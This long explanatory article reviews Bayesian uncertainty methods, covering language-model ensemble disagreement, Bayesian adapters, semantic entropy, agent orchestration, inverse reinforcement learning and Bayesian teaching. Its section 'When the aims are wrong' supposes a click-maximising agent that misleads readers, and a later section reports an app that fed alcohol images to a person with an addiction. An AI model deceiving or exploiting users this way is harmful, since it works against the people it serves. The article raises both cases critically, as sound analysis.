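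The dispute weakened the claim that Bayes' rule automatically gives trustworthy doubt, though it did not refute the rule itself. An engineer who chooses a convenient prior and likelihood and applies the rule correctly may still get too much or too little doubt. Band and colleagues also used the usual workaround in the eye benchmark, adjusting the weight of the KL term for their mean-field networks. In the tests with damaged images, cooling helped against some kinds of noise, made other cases worse and brought little improvement overall, so it is not a general solution for unfamiliar data either.

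### From weights to answers

These experiments date from a time when a 20-layer network was a realistic test. No practical version of the near-exact sampler exists for models with billions of weights, and even a small ensemble of such models takes a lot of computation to train from scratch.

Young's 2026 example of training data from the wrong location affects how to interpret the Indian results, because more American scans might not help a network in India. The entropy split can detect this problem only if the passes disagree, and they often agreed where the network was wrong. The 2025 dispute over models that are too simple raises a similar difficulty, because all versions of such a model may make the same mistake.

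Ghahramani has since combined his chair at Cambridge with a senior research post at Google. Wilson's group at New York University still works on why large networks generalise, and in a 2025 paper Wilson argued that a flexible model with a mild preference for simple solutions explains much of what people find mysterious about deep learning. The group has also trained language models to estimate whether their own answers are correct, using about a thousand graded examples. In 2024 Gal's group at Oxford published a method in *Nature* that leaves a language model's weights unchanged. It samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups.

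## Disagreement among language models: how much ignorance it reveals

Copies of a network may agree because they are all right or because they all make the same mistake, and a measure based on disagreement gives the same reading in both cases. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) estimates how much of a language model's ignorance such a measure misses.

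### The visible and the hidden part

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually followed. With logarithms to base 2, a model that assigned the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit. Even a perfect model has some loss, because text is partly unpredictable, so only the loss above that level is avoidable.

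For a calibrated model, the avoidable loss equals the information about the next token that the preceding text contains but the model doesn't use. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore treat this loss as the model's epistemic uncertainty. A model can be calibrated and still use almost none of that information, like the clinic that told every person their chance was 1%. Because the argument requires calibration, they tested for it by recalibrating 45 versions of public models. This lowered the models' loss by less than 0.34%, which suggests that they were already close to calibrated.

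To combine models into an ensemble, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues take the geometric mean of the models' probabilities for each token and rescale the results so that they add up to one. Adding and subtracting the ensemble's loss then splits the avoidable loss in two:

average loss of the models − unavoidable loss = (average loss of the models − loss of the ensemble) + (loss of the ensemble − unavoidable loss)

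The first bracket is the improvement from pooling. It is zero when the models agree and grows as their predictions move apart, so it is the part that disagreement reveals. The second bracket is the error that remains after pooling, including every mistake the models share, and it cannot be found by comparing the models with each other.

In a made-up example, the next word after a certain passage is "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time. Model A gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 and model B gives it 0.8. The geometric means are 0.632 for "yes" and 0.316 for "no", which rescale to 2/3 and 1/3.

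| Predictor | Probability of "yes" | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 1.000 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.522 |
| Average of the two losses | | 0.761 |
| Ensemble | 0.667 | 0.685 |
| Perfect predictor | 0.9 | 0.469 |

The avoidable loss is 0.761 − 0.469 = 0.292 bits. Disagreement reveals only 0.076 bits of this, which leaves 0.216 bits, or about three quarters of the models' ignorance, undetected. If both models had given "yes" a probability of 2/3, they would have agreed, and the same 0.216 bits would have gone undetected.

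Anyone can calculate the visible 0.076 bits without knowing how often "yes" really follows, because with this kind of pooling it depends only on the two predictions. The hidden part depends on the loss of a perfect predictor, which nobody knows for real text.

The entropy split from the eye studies also misses ignorance that the models share. If both models gave a probability of 2/3, it would classify all 0.918 bits of their entropy as aleatoric, although a perfect predictor would have only 0.469 bits.

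### What happens as models grow

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made 72 comparisons between public models of similar size. The models they compared within the Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi families differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. They also compared Qwen 2.5 models with Qwen 3 models, which differ in their training too. To control more of the conditions, they trained their own small models to predict text one character at a time and measured disagreement in 35 settings. They took the test passages from web pages collected in August 2026 to reduce the chance that a public model had seen them in training.

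In every family, disagreement shrank as models grew, in proportion to N^−γ, where N is the number of weights and γ lay between about 0.08 and 0.20. The hidden part also followed a power law, with a larger exponent. The table gives the effect of making a model ten times larger, calculated from the fitted exponents.

| Family | Disagreement falls by | Hidden error falls by |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 37% | 48% |
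| DataDecide, trained on the C4 collection | 31% | 42% |
| DataDecide, trained on the Dolma collection | 30% | 45% |
| Qwen pairs | 24% | 47% |
| Delphi | 37% | 53% |
| Character-level models | 17% | 32% |

The paper gives two exponents for Pythia's disagreement, 0.138 and 0.200. The table uses 0.200; with 0.138, disagreement would fall by 27%. With either exponent, the avoidable error that disagreement misses shrinks faster than disagreement does, so disagreement accounts for a growing share of avoidable error as models get larger. Low disagreement in an ensemble of large models should therefore be more trustworthy than the same level in an ensemble of small ones. In the larger public models, disagreement was also better than a single model's entropy at identifying the passages where the model had most to learn, judged against the predictions of a much stronger model.

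How fast the visible share grows depends on the estimate of the unavoidable loss, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues regard as the weakest point of their study. At some plausible values of that loss, the share hardly rises. The law for disagreement does not depend on this estimate. More training data did not change the disagreement much once the character-level models had been trained on about 25 bytes of text per weight.

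Running an ensemble of two models takes about as much computation as running a single model twice the size, and in most of the tests the single larger model predicted better. The gap narrowed as the models got larger, and some ensembles predicted better on specialised material such as chess games, music notation and formal proofs. For ordinary text at the sizes tested, measuring disagreement usually means accepting slightly worse predictions.

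### The price of a shared history

Training several large language models from scratch is expensive, so engineers look for ways to get different models out of one training run. One way is to train a single model for a while, then make copies and continue training each on the remaining data in a different order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried this with their character-level models and compared the copies' disagreement with that of models trained separately from the start. If the copies share a fraction s of their training, the fraction of disagreement lost is approximately

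0.857 × s^0.445

Much of what makes one model differ from another seems to be settled early in training. When models share the first tenth of their training, about 31% of the disagreement between them is lost, and when they share the first half, 63% is lost. If the formula still holds at nine tenths, the loss is 82%.

Another method, which takes even less computation, is to leave the trained model unchanged and add small adapters to it, usually by low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers, and one table might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or nearly 17 million weights. LoRA freezes this table and adds to it the product of two thin ones, for example one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096. Training adjusts only the 65,536 numbers in these two thin tables. The adapter can change the model's behaviour for a particular task, but only in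 a limited number of directions.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained pairs of adapters on a model that had completed 62.5% of its training. The paired adapters disagreed a quarter to half as much as full copies branched from the same point. By the formula, full copies disagree about 30% as much as separate models, so the adapters disagreed roughly 8 to 15% as much as separate models.

These results count against any method that estimates uncertainty by varying one trained model, because the variants share nearly all their training and therefore nearly all their mistakes. The passes of a dropout network also come from a single training run, although the study did not test dropout. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded models for disagreeing during training, disagreement rose at every model size, but the individual models got worse and the ensemble barely improved.

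Another approach is to let adapters specialise. *Soft Specialists* (Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan, 2026) points out that a Bayesian posterior with plenty of data settles on the single setting of the weights that fits best on average, even where two specialists would predict better together. The paper's method trains several adapters on a frozen model and directs each example mainly to the adapters that already predict it well. If one adapter gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, the strongest version of the method splits the learning signal between them 80 to 20. Where the people who supplied the training data contradict each other, different adapters can fit different sides, which makes the conflict visible. However, the adapters still share whatever the frozen model gets wrong.

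### Bayesian adapters

Fine-tuning on a small dataset often makes a language model overconfident. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, address this by replacing the fixed numbers in an adapter with a probability distribution. To limit computation, they put the distribution on a small random matrix, 9 by 9 in most of the experiments, and expand each draw from it into a full adapter. Each draw produces slightly different predictions, and the system averages the predictions from a few draws.

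Training takes 1.23 times as long as with ordinary LoRA and needs almost no extra memory. Answering takes about 1.5 times as long with two draws and 2.8 times as long with four. A user who does not need the measure of doubt can merge the average adapter into the model, and answering then takes no extra time.

Lin and colleagues judge the method mainly by its calibration error. They group answers by the model's confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers, and average the gaps. On a small set of sentence puzzles called WinoGrande-S, the error fell from 30.8 percentage points with ordinary LoRA to 4.9. On a set of mathematics problems, it fell from 12.2 to 5.8 for a model with 14 billion weights and from 9.0 to 6.3 for one with 30 billion, and neither model lost accuracy. The method also reduced the error on unfamiliar subjects. When a model trained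 on school science answered health questions, the error was 12.9 points, compared with 34.2 for ordinary LoRA.

Simpler methods sometimes did better. The Bayesian adapter had the lowest calibration error on only two of six reasoning benchmarks. On a set of hard science questions, its error was 9.2 points, compared with 4.6 for temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by one fitted number. Temperature scaling makes the stated probabilities less extreme without identifying which questions the model is ignorant of, so a low calibration error does not show that a method has found the hidden part of the model's uncertainty.

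### Variational training at scale

Emtiyaz Khan, who leads the Adaptive Bayesian Intelligence Team at the RIKEN research institute in Tokyo, wants to build the distribution in from the start of training. His team's method, IVON, is a form of mean-field variational inference. Earlier versions performed poorly on large networks. IVON avoids most of the extra computation needed to give every weight a bell curve because of a mathematical coincidence, which *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025) explains. Adam, the standard training algorithm, already keeps a running number for each weight to set the step size. IVON's updates are almost identical, but it also uses its running number to set the width of the weight's bell curve. At each step, IVON adds random noise of that width to the weights before calculating how to change them.

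Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, found that IVON matched or beat Adam when they trained image classifiers and GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch, with nearly the same amount of computation. Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, then used IVON to train adapters for a Llama model with 3 billion weights. Average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks rose from 79.5% to 80.8%, and the calibration error fell from 18.7 to 13.3 points. Averaging over ten sampled adapters lowered the calibration error further, to 10.1 points. A rival Bayesian adapter had a calibration error of 5.4 points but was less accurate than ordinary training.

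The newest work uses the distribution over networks mainly as a source of variety. In *Train for Many, Update with One*, Lim, Minut and colleagues (2026) consider problems where a system can make several attempts and only one has to succeed. If a randomly drawn network fails a problem with probability F, then K independent draws all fail with probability F^K. To reduce that probability, training should weight each problem by K × F^(K−1). With ten attempts, a problem that 90% of draws fail gets a weight of 3.9, and one that half of them fail gets 0.02, because some other attempt will almost certainly solve it. Lim and colleagues estimate F from a running average of past failures, so each training step needs only one sampled network instead of ten. In a maze-solving test, each step took 12.3% as long as it did with the direct method.

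They also trained a language model with 4 billion weights on mathematics. With eight attempts per problem, it solved an average of 60.4% of problems across five benchmarks, compared with 59.6% for the best rival method. With a single attempt, it solved 40.2%, while the same rival solved 43.0%. Such variety is useful only if something can pick out the correct attempt. In the maze test, at least one of ten attempts was right for 91.3% of the mazes, but the system selected a right answer for only 88.0%.

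Outside RIKEN, Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, used IVON's noise to make language models try more varied solutions while learning by trial and error. Average mathematics scores for two models rose from 43.0% to 44.0% and from 45.4% to 46.9%, with standard errors of about half a point or less. However, in *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a competing method, IVON broke down in 14 of 20 runs on a network with 83 weights, even after an exhaustive search for good settings. A result from such a small network is weak evidence about language models, but it shows that IVON cannot always be directly substituted for Adam.

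The RIKEN group now hopes to train models more cheaply and to let them keep learning without forgetting. *Variational AI*, a project by Khan's colleague Thomas Möllenhoff, has the same stated aims. Khan's *継続的ベイズ推論の改善* ("Improving continual Bayesian inference") reports that the group ran preliminary tests on open language models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights between October 2025 and March 2026. IVON is limited as a measure of doubt because all its samples lie close to the weights from a single training run. The branching experiments suggest that such samples will miss most of the disagreement between separately trained models, though Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did not test IVON in those experiments.

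### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy, the method from Gal's group in Oxford, needs no access to a model's weights. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that the method puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "10 cents" and "$0.10" count as one. Suppose someone asks a language model how much a ball costs if a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The system samples ten answers, all worded differently, of which seven mean ten cents and three mean five cents. The entropy over wordings is 3.3 bits, which suggests great uncertainty, but the entropy over the two groups is 0.88 bits.

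The method measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when the weights stay fixed. It does not distinguish ignorance from legitimate variety, so a request to name any river in France would also score high. If all ten answers were "ten cents", the semantic entropy would be zero, even though the right answer is five. Liang and colleagues describe a mathematics question on which a small model's samples agreed on a wrong answer while its internal activity still carried signs of uncertainty. Reading those signs requires a separate detector trained on labelled examples.

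The other drawback is the amount of computation, because the system must generate several complete answers to every question and then compare them. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models* (Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs less computation. It works for diffusion language models, which begin with a blank text and fill it in over many steps, revising many words at once. The method compares the meaning of the intermediate drafts with that of the final answer, and gives a low uncertainty score if the drafts settle early. On eight datasets and four models, it performed nearly as well as the best methods based on repeated sampling, and the computation it added was up to 100 times smaller. Most language models write from left to right and produce no such drafts.

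### Beliefs in the software that directs agents

Because of these difficulties, some researchers propose putting the Bayesian part in the software that directs AI agents rather than in the language model. Theodore Papamarkou and 29 others, including Khan and Wilson, argue for this in the 2026 paper *Position: agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent*. Such software decides which model or tool to call, when to stop and when to ask a person. It can keep a probability for what matters to the task, such as whether a program works, and treat each model's output as evidence about it.

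For example, suppose the software gives a draft program a 60% chance of passing its tests, and a reviewing model approves 90% of the drafts that pass and 30% of those that fail (these numbers are invented). An approval triples the odds, from 1.5 to 4.5, which raises the chance to 82%. A second approval from the same reviewer would raise it to 93% if the errors were independent, but that is as doubtful here as it was for the two screening tests. Papamarkou and his co-authors therefore raise the likelihoods from a doubtful source to a power below one. With a power of 0.5, two approvals count as one and the chance stays at 82%. This is the reverse of a cold posterior, which counts evidence more than once. The software then runs another check only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost, as the doctor did with the biopsy.

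Papamarkou and his co-authors answer several objections. One is that current language models can organise this kind of work if they are prompted well. They admit there is little evidence that lacking explicit probabilities holds such systems back, but expect it to matter more as tasks become longer and mistakes more serious. Another objection is that reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and worst-case planning can produce good decisions without a posterior. They reply that explicit beliefs make it easier to judge whether more information is worth getting and when to hand a case to a person. Both replies are predictions, as the paper's examples are design sketches and it reports no experiment in which a Bayesian director beats a well-prompted one.

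A more serious difficulty is estimating the likelihoods. The reviewer's 90% and 30% have to come from past tasks with known outcomes, and they may change whenever someone updates the model. Tests supply the outcomes for code, but the outcome of legal advice or a research plan may take years to emerge or never become clear. Papamarkou and his co-authors recommend recalibrating frequently and handing the decision to a person when the belief is fragile. They also warn that models with the same design, training data or prompts give correlated evidence. If five reviewers are built from the same base model, the director may become very confident because of a mistake they all share.

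### When the aims are wrong

A common objection to this research, shared by some who work on it, is that measuring uncertainty does not help a system whose aims are wrong. For example, if a news site builds an agent to maximise clicks, excellent estimates of which headlines will mislead readers into clicking will let it mislead them more efficiently. The agent may never have reason to ask anyone for help, because it is not uncertain about what to maximise.

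Defenders of Bayesian methods have two replies. One is that knowing where a system is ignorant helps people decide when to supervise it, a use that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also mention. This helps with an agent in an unfamiliar situation, but not with the headline writer, which is doing a familiar task. The other reply is to make the system uncertain about its aims. The first requirement in *Position* is that the directing software should treat costs and benefits as unknown, give them prior probabilities where appropriate and revise them in response to feedback. A reader's complaint would then be evidence about what the site should be trying to achieve.

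This answers the objection in principle, but only for aims the designer included among the hypotheses. If every candidate aim leaves out the reader's interest in the truth, the misleading headline may rank highest under all of them, and that agreement will look like confidence.

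## Inferring what a person wants from what they choose

The articles a reader opens or abandons halfway are evidence about what a news site should aim for, just as the reader's complaints are. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for using such evidence. These methods start with behaviour and look for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for the behaviour that scores highest.

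One reason to infer a person's goal instead of copying their behaviour is that the goal is often much simpler. In the interview by Wiblin and Harris, Christian gives the example of driving. A list of what a good driver does in every traffic situation would be enormous, but the driver's aims are roughly to avoid hitting things, keep to the speed limit and stay to the right unless passing. A machine that has inferred the goal may also perform better than the person it learned from. At Stanford, a system controlling a model helicopter inferred what a human pilot was trying to do from the pilot's remote-control attempts at stunts, then flew the stunts better than the pilot could.

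### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first machine-learning algorithms for the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They characterized all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and there are many. Someone who walks from the station to a café every morning may want the coffee, the warm seat or a chat with the barista. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change which action is best. A reward function that is zero everywhere also fits, because it makes all actions equally good.

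Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the all-zero function, but there is no reason to expect a person's real goals to be the ones with the widest margin.

For some purposes the ambiguity doesn't matter. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from other cars. A machine that matches the expert's average on every feature gets the same score as the expert, whatever the weights are. Their algorithm can therefore perform nearly as well as the expert, judged by the expert's true reward function, even if it never recovers that function. This is enough for a machine that repeats a task in the same conditions, but not for one that has to decide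 what the expert would want somewhere new.

### A prior over goals and a model of choice

Instead of choosing one reward function, Ramachandran and Amir compute a posterior over all of them. This takes a prior over reward functions and a likelihood that links a person's goals to their actions. Their likelihood is

P(action | R) ∝ exp(k × Q(action, R))

R is the reward function, and Q is the total reward the person can expect under R from taking this action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one. The rationality parameter k is a measure of how reliably the person picks the better option. Better actions are exponentially more likely, and mistakes are most common when two options are almost equally good.

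Suppose a person leaves a station for either a café to the west or a library to the east, and an assistant gives each goal a probability of 50%. A step west is worth 2 more than a step east if the person wants the café, and 2 less if they want the library. With k = 1, the probability that they step west is e² / (e² + 1), or 88%, if they want the café and 12% if they want the library. A step west therefore multiplies the odds on the café by e², or about 7.4. The assistant's probability for the café rises from 50% to 88% after one step west and to 98% after two.

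The result depends heavily on k:

| Assumed k | Belief in the café after one step west | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.8% | 99.999% |
| 1 | 88% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 62% | 73% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 12% | 2% |

With k = 0 the person wanders at random, so the steps carry no information about the goal. A negative k describes someone who chooses badly on purpose, and the same steps count as evidence for the library. Setting k too high is a more realistic error. If the person's true k is 1, someone heading to the library takes a first step west 12% of the time. After seeing that step, an assistant that assumes k = 3 will be 99.8% sure of the wrong goal.

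Multiplying the odds at every step also requires assumptions about the person. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person is trying to maximise reward, is not exploring, and follows a policy that does not change over time. A visitor who walks west to look for a street map is exploring, so the assistant will wrongly infer that the visitor wants to go to the café.

The prior can encode knowledge about the kind of task. In many tasks, most situations have a reward close to zero, so a prior that favours such rewards makes sense. For journeys and puzzles, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior under which each reward is probably either very low or very high, because a few situations are the goal and the rest are not. For adventure games, they use a prior that links the rewards of similar situations. For example, once the player has the treasure, whether a door is locked makes no difference to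 the reward. They also show that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of their own. If the expert is perfect and the whole policy is known, Ng and Russell's method returns the most probable reward function under one particular prior.

Computing the posterior is the hard part. Q depends on the best possible future behaviour, so in principle each new reward function requires solving a new planning problem. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm moves through possible reward functions and only compares them with each other, like Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the sampler from the study of near-exact posteriors. It saves work by keeping the last solution and repairing it only when it stops being optimal. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead samples the values of actions and works back to the rewards, which is a much simpler calculation. This makes Hamiltonian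 Monte Carlo practical here and extends the approach to tasks with continuous quantities such as position and speed. In their survey of the field, Arora and Doshi (2018) identify the growth in computation on larger problems as one of the main obstacles.

Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 situations. One simulated expert had stopped learning a little short of the best policy, and another planned only a limited number of steps ahead. For both experts, the Bayesian method recovered the rewards more accurately and produced better policies than Ng and Russell's algorithm. No people took part in the tests, and the simulated experts' mistakes were fairly mild.

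People seem to reason about each other in a similar way. Christian mentions that children of about 18 months who see an adult try and fail to reach a clothes peg will work out that the adult wants it and hand it over. In experiments published in 2009, Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum at MIT showed adults animations of a figure moving through a simple maze, stopped each animation partway and asked how likely each of several places was to be the figure's goal. They compared the answers with those of a model they called inverse planning, which applied Bayes' rule to the figure's steps on the assumption that the steps were mostly efficient. The model's answers were close to the volunteers' average. This is good evidence about how people attribute goals, but weaker evidence that the attributions are correct, since an animated figure has no wishes to check them against.

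### Wanting it or getting it wrong

An assistant that does not know k might try to infer it along with the goal. Suppose it starts with equal chances for k = 1 and k = −1. After two steps west, it gives a 49% probability that the person wants the café and is walking towards it, and a 49% probability that the person wants the library and is walking away from it. Its belief that the person wants the café stays at 50% however far they walk. If the assistant instead starts out 99% sure that k = 1, that belief climbs towards 99% and stops there. The limit comes entirely from what the assistant assumed about k, because the walk provides no evidence about k.

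Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this result. They describe a person as a reward function together with a planner, which is whatever process turns the reward function into behaviour, biases included. For any behaviour and any reward function at all, some planner connects the two. The walk west, for example, has at least these explanations:

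| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| To reach the café | Takes the best step |
| To stay away from the café | Always takes the worst step |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit |
| To take exactly these steps, for their own sake | Takes the best step |

More observation can resolve some other ambiguities, such as whether the person comes for the coffee or the barista, because one can watch what they do on the barista's day off. But it cannot resolve this one. Even when Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, all four kinds of explanation still fit. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the two, points out that data can never change the relative probability of two theories that make identical predictions.

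Regret is the reward an agent loses by not taking the best course of action. Whatever a machine does in this position, there is a reward function consistent with the person's behaviour under which its regret is at least half of the worst possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simpler explanation, as scientists usually do when theories fit equally well, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the third and fourth explanations in the table contain almost nothing else, so they are among the simplest available. The second is the first with two minus signs added, so it is barely longer.

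They also argue that the explanation most people would accept is more complicated than these. Psychologists have found that irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, affect how much that person will pay for goods, and that the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what shoppers want would have to work out exactly how much each such bias affects their choices. This part of the argument is a conjecture, supported by reasons but not proved. The measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the right explanation is short, but one would need to know the right explanation first.

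We lose little by ruling out the possibility that the pedestrian hates cafés and always walks towards them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people judge each other's wishes all the time and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as a sensible wish or a typical mistake, which they call normative assumptions, and that a machine needs some of these too. Their result is more troubling when two explanations are believable.

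### When a habit is not a wish

Christian's book describes a system that observes an alcoholic and infers that one of the person's goals is to drink a lot. In the interview, he said the example is not hypothetical. Someone he knows with an alcohol addiction told him that Instagram, or a similar app, had detected that they stare at pictures of alcohol and kept showing them more. Such apps record how long each picture stays on the screen, so a person can reveal this interest without clicking on anything.

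The choice model with k handles this case badly because it treats each mistake as independent of the others. Suppose that having a drink is worth 2 more than abstaining to a person who wants to drink and 2 less to one who does not, with k = 1 as before. Ten evenings of drinking then multiply the odds that the person wants to drink by e²⁰, or about 485 million. If one weakness accounts for all ten evenings, they are closer to a single piece of evidence, just as two false positives in a screening test are when the same cyst causes both.

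Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman responded in 2015 by adding specific biases to the choice model. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, their Bayesian method infers a person's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of a future reward by 1 plus a constant times the delay. For example, a drink at 8 p.m. might be worth 6 to a person and a clear head at 8 a.m. the next day worth 12, with a constant of 0.1 per hour. At noon, the discounted values are 6 / 1.8 = 3.3 for the drink and 12 / 3 = 4 for the clear head, so the person resolves not to drink. At 8 p.m., the values are 6 for the drink and 12 / 2.2 = 5.5 for the clear head, so the person drinks.

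Christian points out that a person who can't resist a drink in the fridge may still pour away all the alcohol in the house. The model predicts this behaviour, but someone who simply liked drinking would have no reason to do it, so it is strong evidence of a conflict between the noon and evening preferences. An app that records only what its user looks at in the evening will never collect this kind of evidence. Christian adds that there are no good formal models yet of how people arrange their own temptations, and worries about a period in which machines can optimise very well for an "impoverished model of what people want".

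This makes the problem manageable by accepting the conclusion of the impossibility result. Hyperbolic discounting helps only because the researchers had already decided that it is a plausible weakness and that seeking out what one hates is not. The behaviour can then show which of the listed biases a person has, but a bias missing from the list will still look like a preference. A more flexible method, which Armstrong and Mindermann call promising, starts from the model with k and uses a neural network to adjust the planner to fit someone who errs systematically. Starting near rationality is also a normative assumption, though a mild one.

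People can also say what they want. Wiblin mentions the book's suggestion that people should be able to inspect the values a system has attributed to them and correct it, for example by saying that they are trying to drink less. Christian considers this extremely important. Formally, speech is another kind of behaviour and needs its own likelihood. So do the reward functions that designers write down, which inverse reward design treats as evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Still, the errors in what a drinker says at noon have different causes from the errors in what they do at night, so combining both kinds of evidence is more informative than collecting more of either.

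### Learning to update from a Bayesian teacher

Most assistants today are language models, which have no explicit prior or likelihood. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models learn a person's preferences from the person's choices as Bayes' rule requires.

An assistant recommends flights to a simulated user over five rounds. In each round, it sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one, and the user then reveals which one they prefer. In one example, the assistant first recommends a flight of over ten hours with two stops for $100, but the user prefers a non-stop flight of under four and a half hours for $750. This user may want a shorter flight, fewer stops or even a higher price. In the next round, the user prefers a flight that is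 15 minutes shorter and costs $80 more than another with the same number of stops, so stops are a less likely explanation for that choice.

A user may strongly or weakly prefer high or low values of each feature, or have no preference. These five possibilities for each of four features give 625 combinations, or 624 without the user who is indifferent to everything, whom the study leaves out. With so few combinations, a program can apply Bayes' rule exactly. This Bayesian assistant starts with equal probabilities and updates them according to which sets of preferences are compatible with each choice. After each round, Qiu and colleagues measured how often an assistant predicted the user's choice in 100 new sets of three flights, where guessing would be right 33% of the time.

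The Bayesian assistant was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Most of the language models hardly improved. Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights stayed at 37%, and GPT-4.1 Mini went from 40% to 42%. Llama 3 with 70 billion weights did best, rising from 45% to 58%, which matched the Bayesian assistant's accuracy after one round. Human volunteers who played the assistant went from 39% to 47%. Asking the models to reason step by step, giving them the flights as plain numbers or extending the conversation to 30 rounds made no meaningful difference. Van Steenkiste and Linzen explain in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (2026) that the models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

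Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models on example conversations, ten for each simulated user. In one version, the assistant in the examples always recommended the flight the user preferred, as if it already knew the user's preferences. In the other, the examples came from the Bayesian assistant, which was often wrong in the early rounds. The table gives accuracy in per cent after the first and fifth rounds.

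| Model | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 → 37 | 50 → 61 | 57 → 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 → 38 | 48 → 62 | 57 → 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 → 37 | 43 → 53 | 55 → 68 |

Surprisingly, the model learned more from the Bayesian assistant, which makes mistakes, than from a teacher that is always right. Qiu and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that the Bayesian examples show a model how to stay uncertain and revise its guesses. There is also a statistical reason to expect it. In the first round, the conversation contains no information about what the user likes, so the correct answer is partly random given what the model can see. The Bayesian assistant's recommendation depends only on information the model also has, which makes it easier to learn from a limited number of examples. With enough conversations, training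 on correct answers might catch up, since the randomness would average out.

The trained models did more than memorise flights. Those trained by the Bayesian assistant agreed with it about 80% of the time, and the Gemma version gave more weight to choices that revealed more about the user. The training also carried over to hotel recommendations and to a simulated shop with real products, where shoppers want things like a machine-washable shirt in size XL. Nobody knows how to write an exact Bayesian assistant for the shop, because the list of possible wishes is too long. The next table gives the percentage accuracy on these two tasks after the last round.

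| Model and training | Hotels | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, untrained | 37 | 54 |
| Gemma 2 9B, correct answers | 53 | 61 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Bayesian assistant | 66 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 41 | 59 |
| Llama 3 8B, correct answers | 56 | 63 |
| Llama 3 8B, Bayesian assistant | 65 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, untrained | 36 | 43 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, correct answers | 48 | 66 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Bayesian assistant | 59 | 69 |

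Training directly on shopping conversations worked even better, so the transfer is only partial. The models are also old and small by late-2026 standards. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether larger models, or those trained to reason in words, would benefit in the same way.

The most informative test replaced the simulated users with 500 real people, who first stated their preferences and then chose flights. All the assistants did much worse than with simulated users, because people's choices did not always match their stated preferences. The untrained models started well, since most people like cheap flights, but did not improve over the rounds. The models trained on the Bayesian assistant improved, and beat the untrained ones for at least some of the three model families. They also beat the Bayesian assistant.

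The choice model helps to explain this last result. The simulated users always pick the flight that suits them best, which amounts to an extremely large k, and the Bayesian assistant assumes that every user does the same. When a real person clicks carelessly, the assistant can rule out that person's true preferences. A language model trained to imitate the assistant learns this reasoning only approximately, which seems to make it less sensitive to such mistakes. A Bayesian assistant with a realistic k might have worked better, both on its own and as a teacher for the language model.

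### Whether the trained models hold beliefs

A model can imitate a Bayesian assistant's recommendations without keeping anything like a probability for each preference. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues looked for such probabilities inside the trained models (*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, October 2026). The University of Tübingen led the study, and Linlu Qiu and Tal Linzen from the original team took part.

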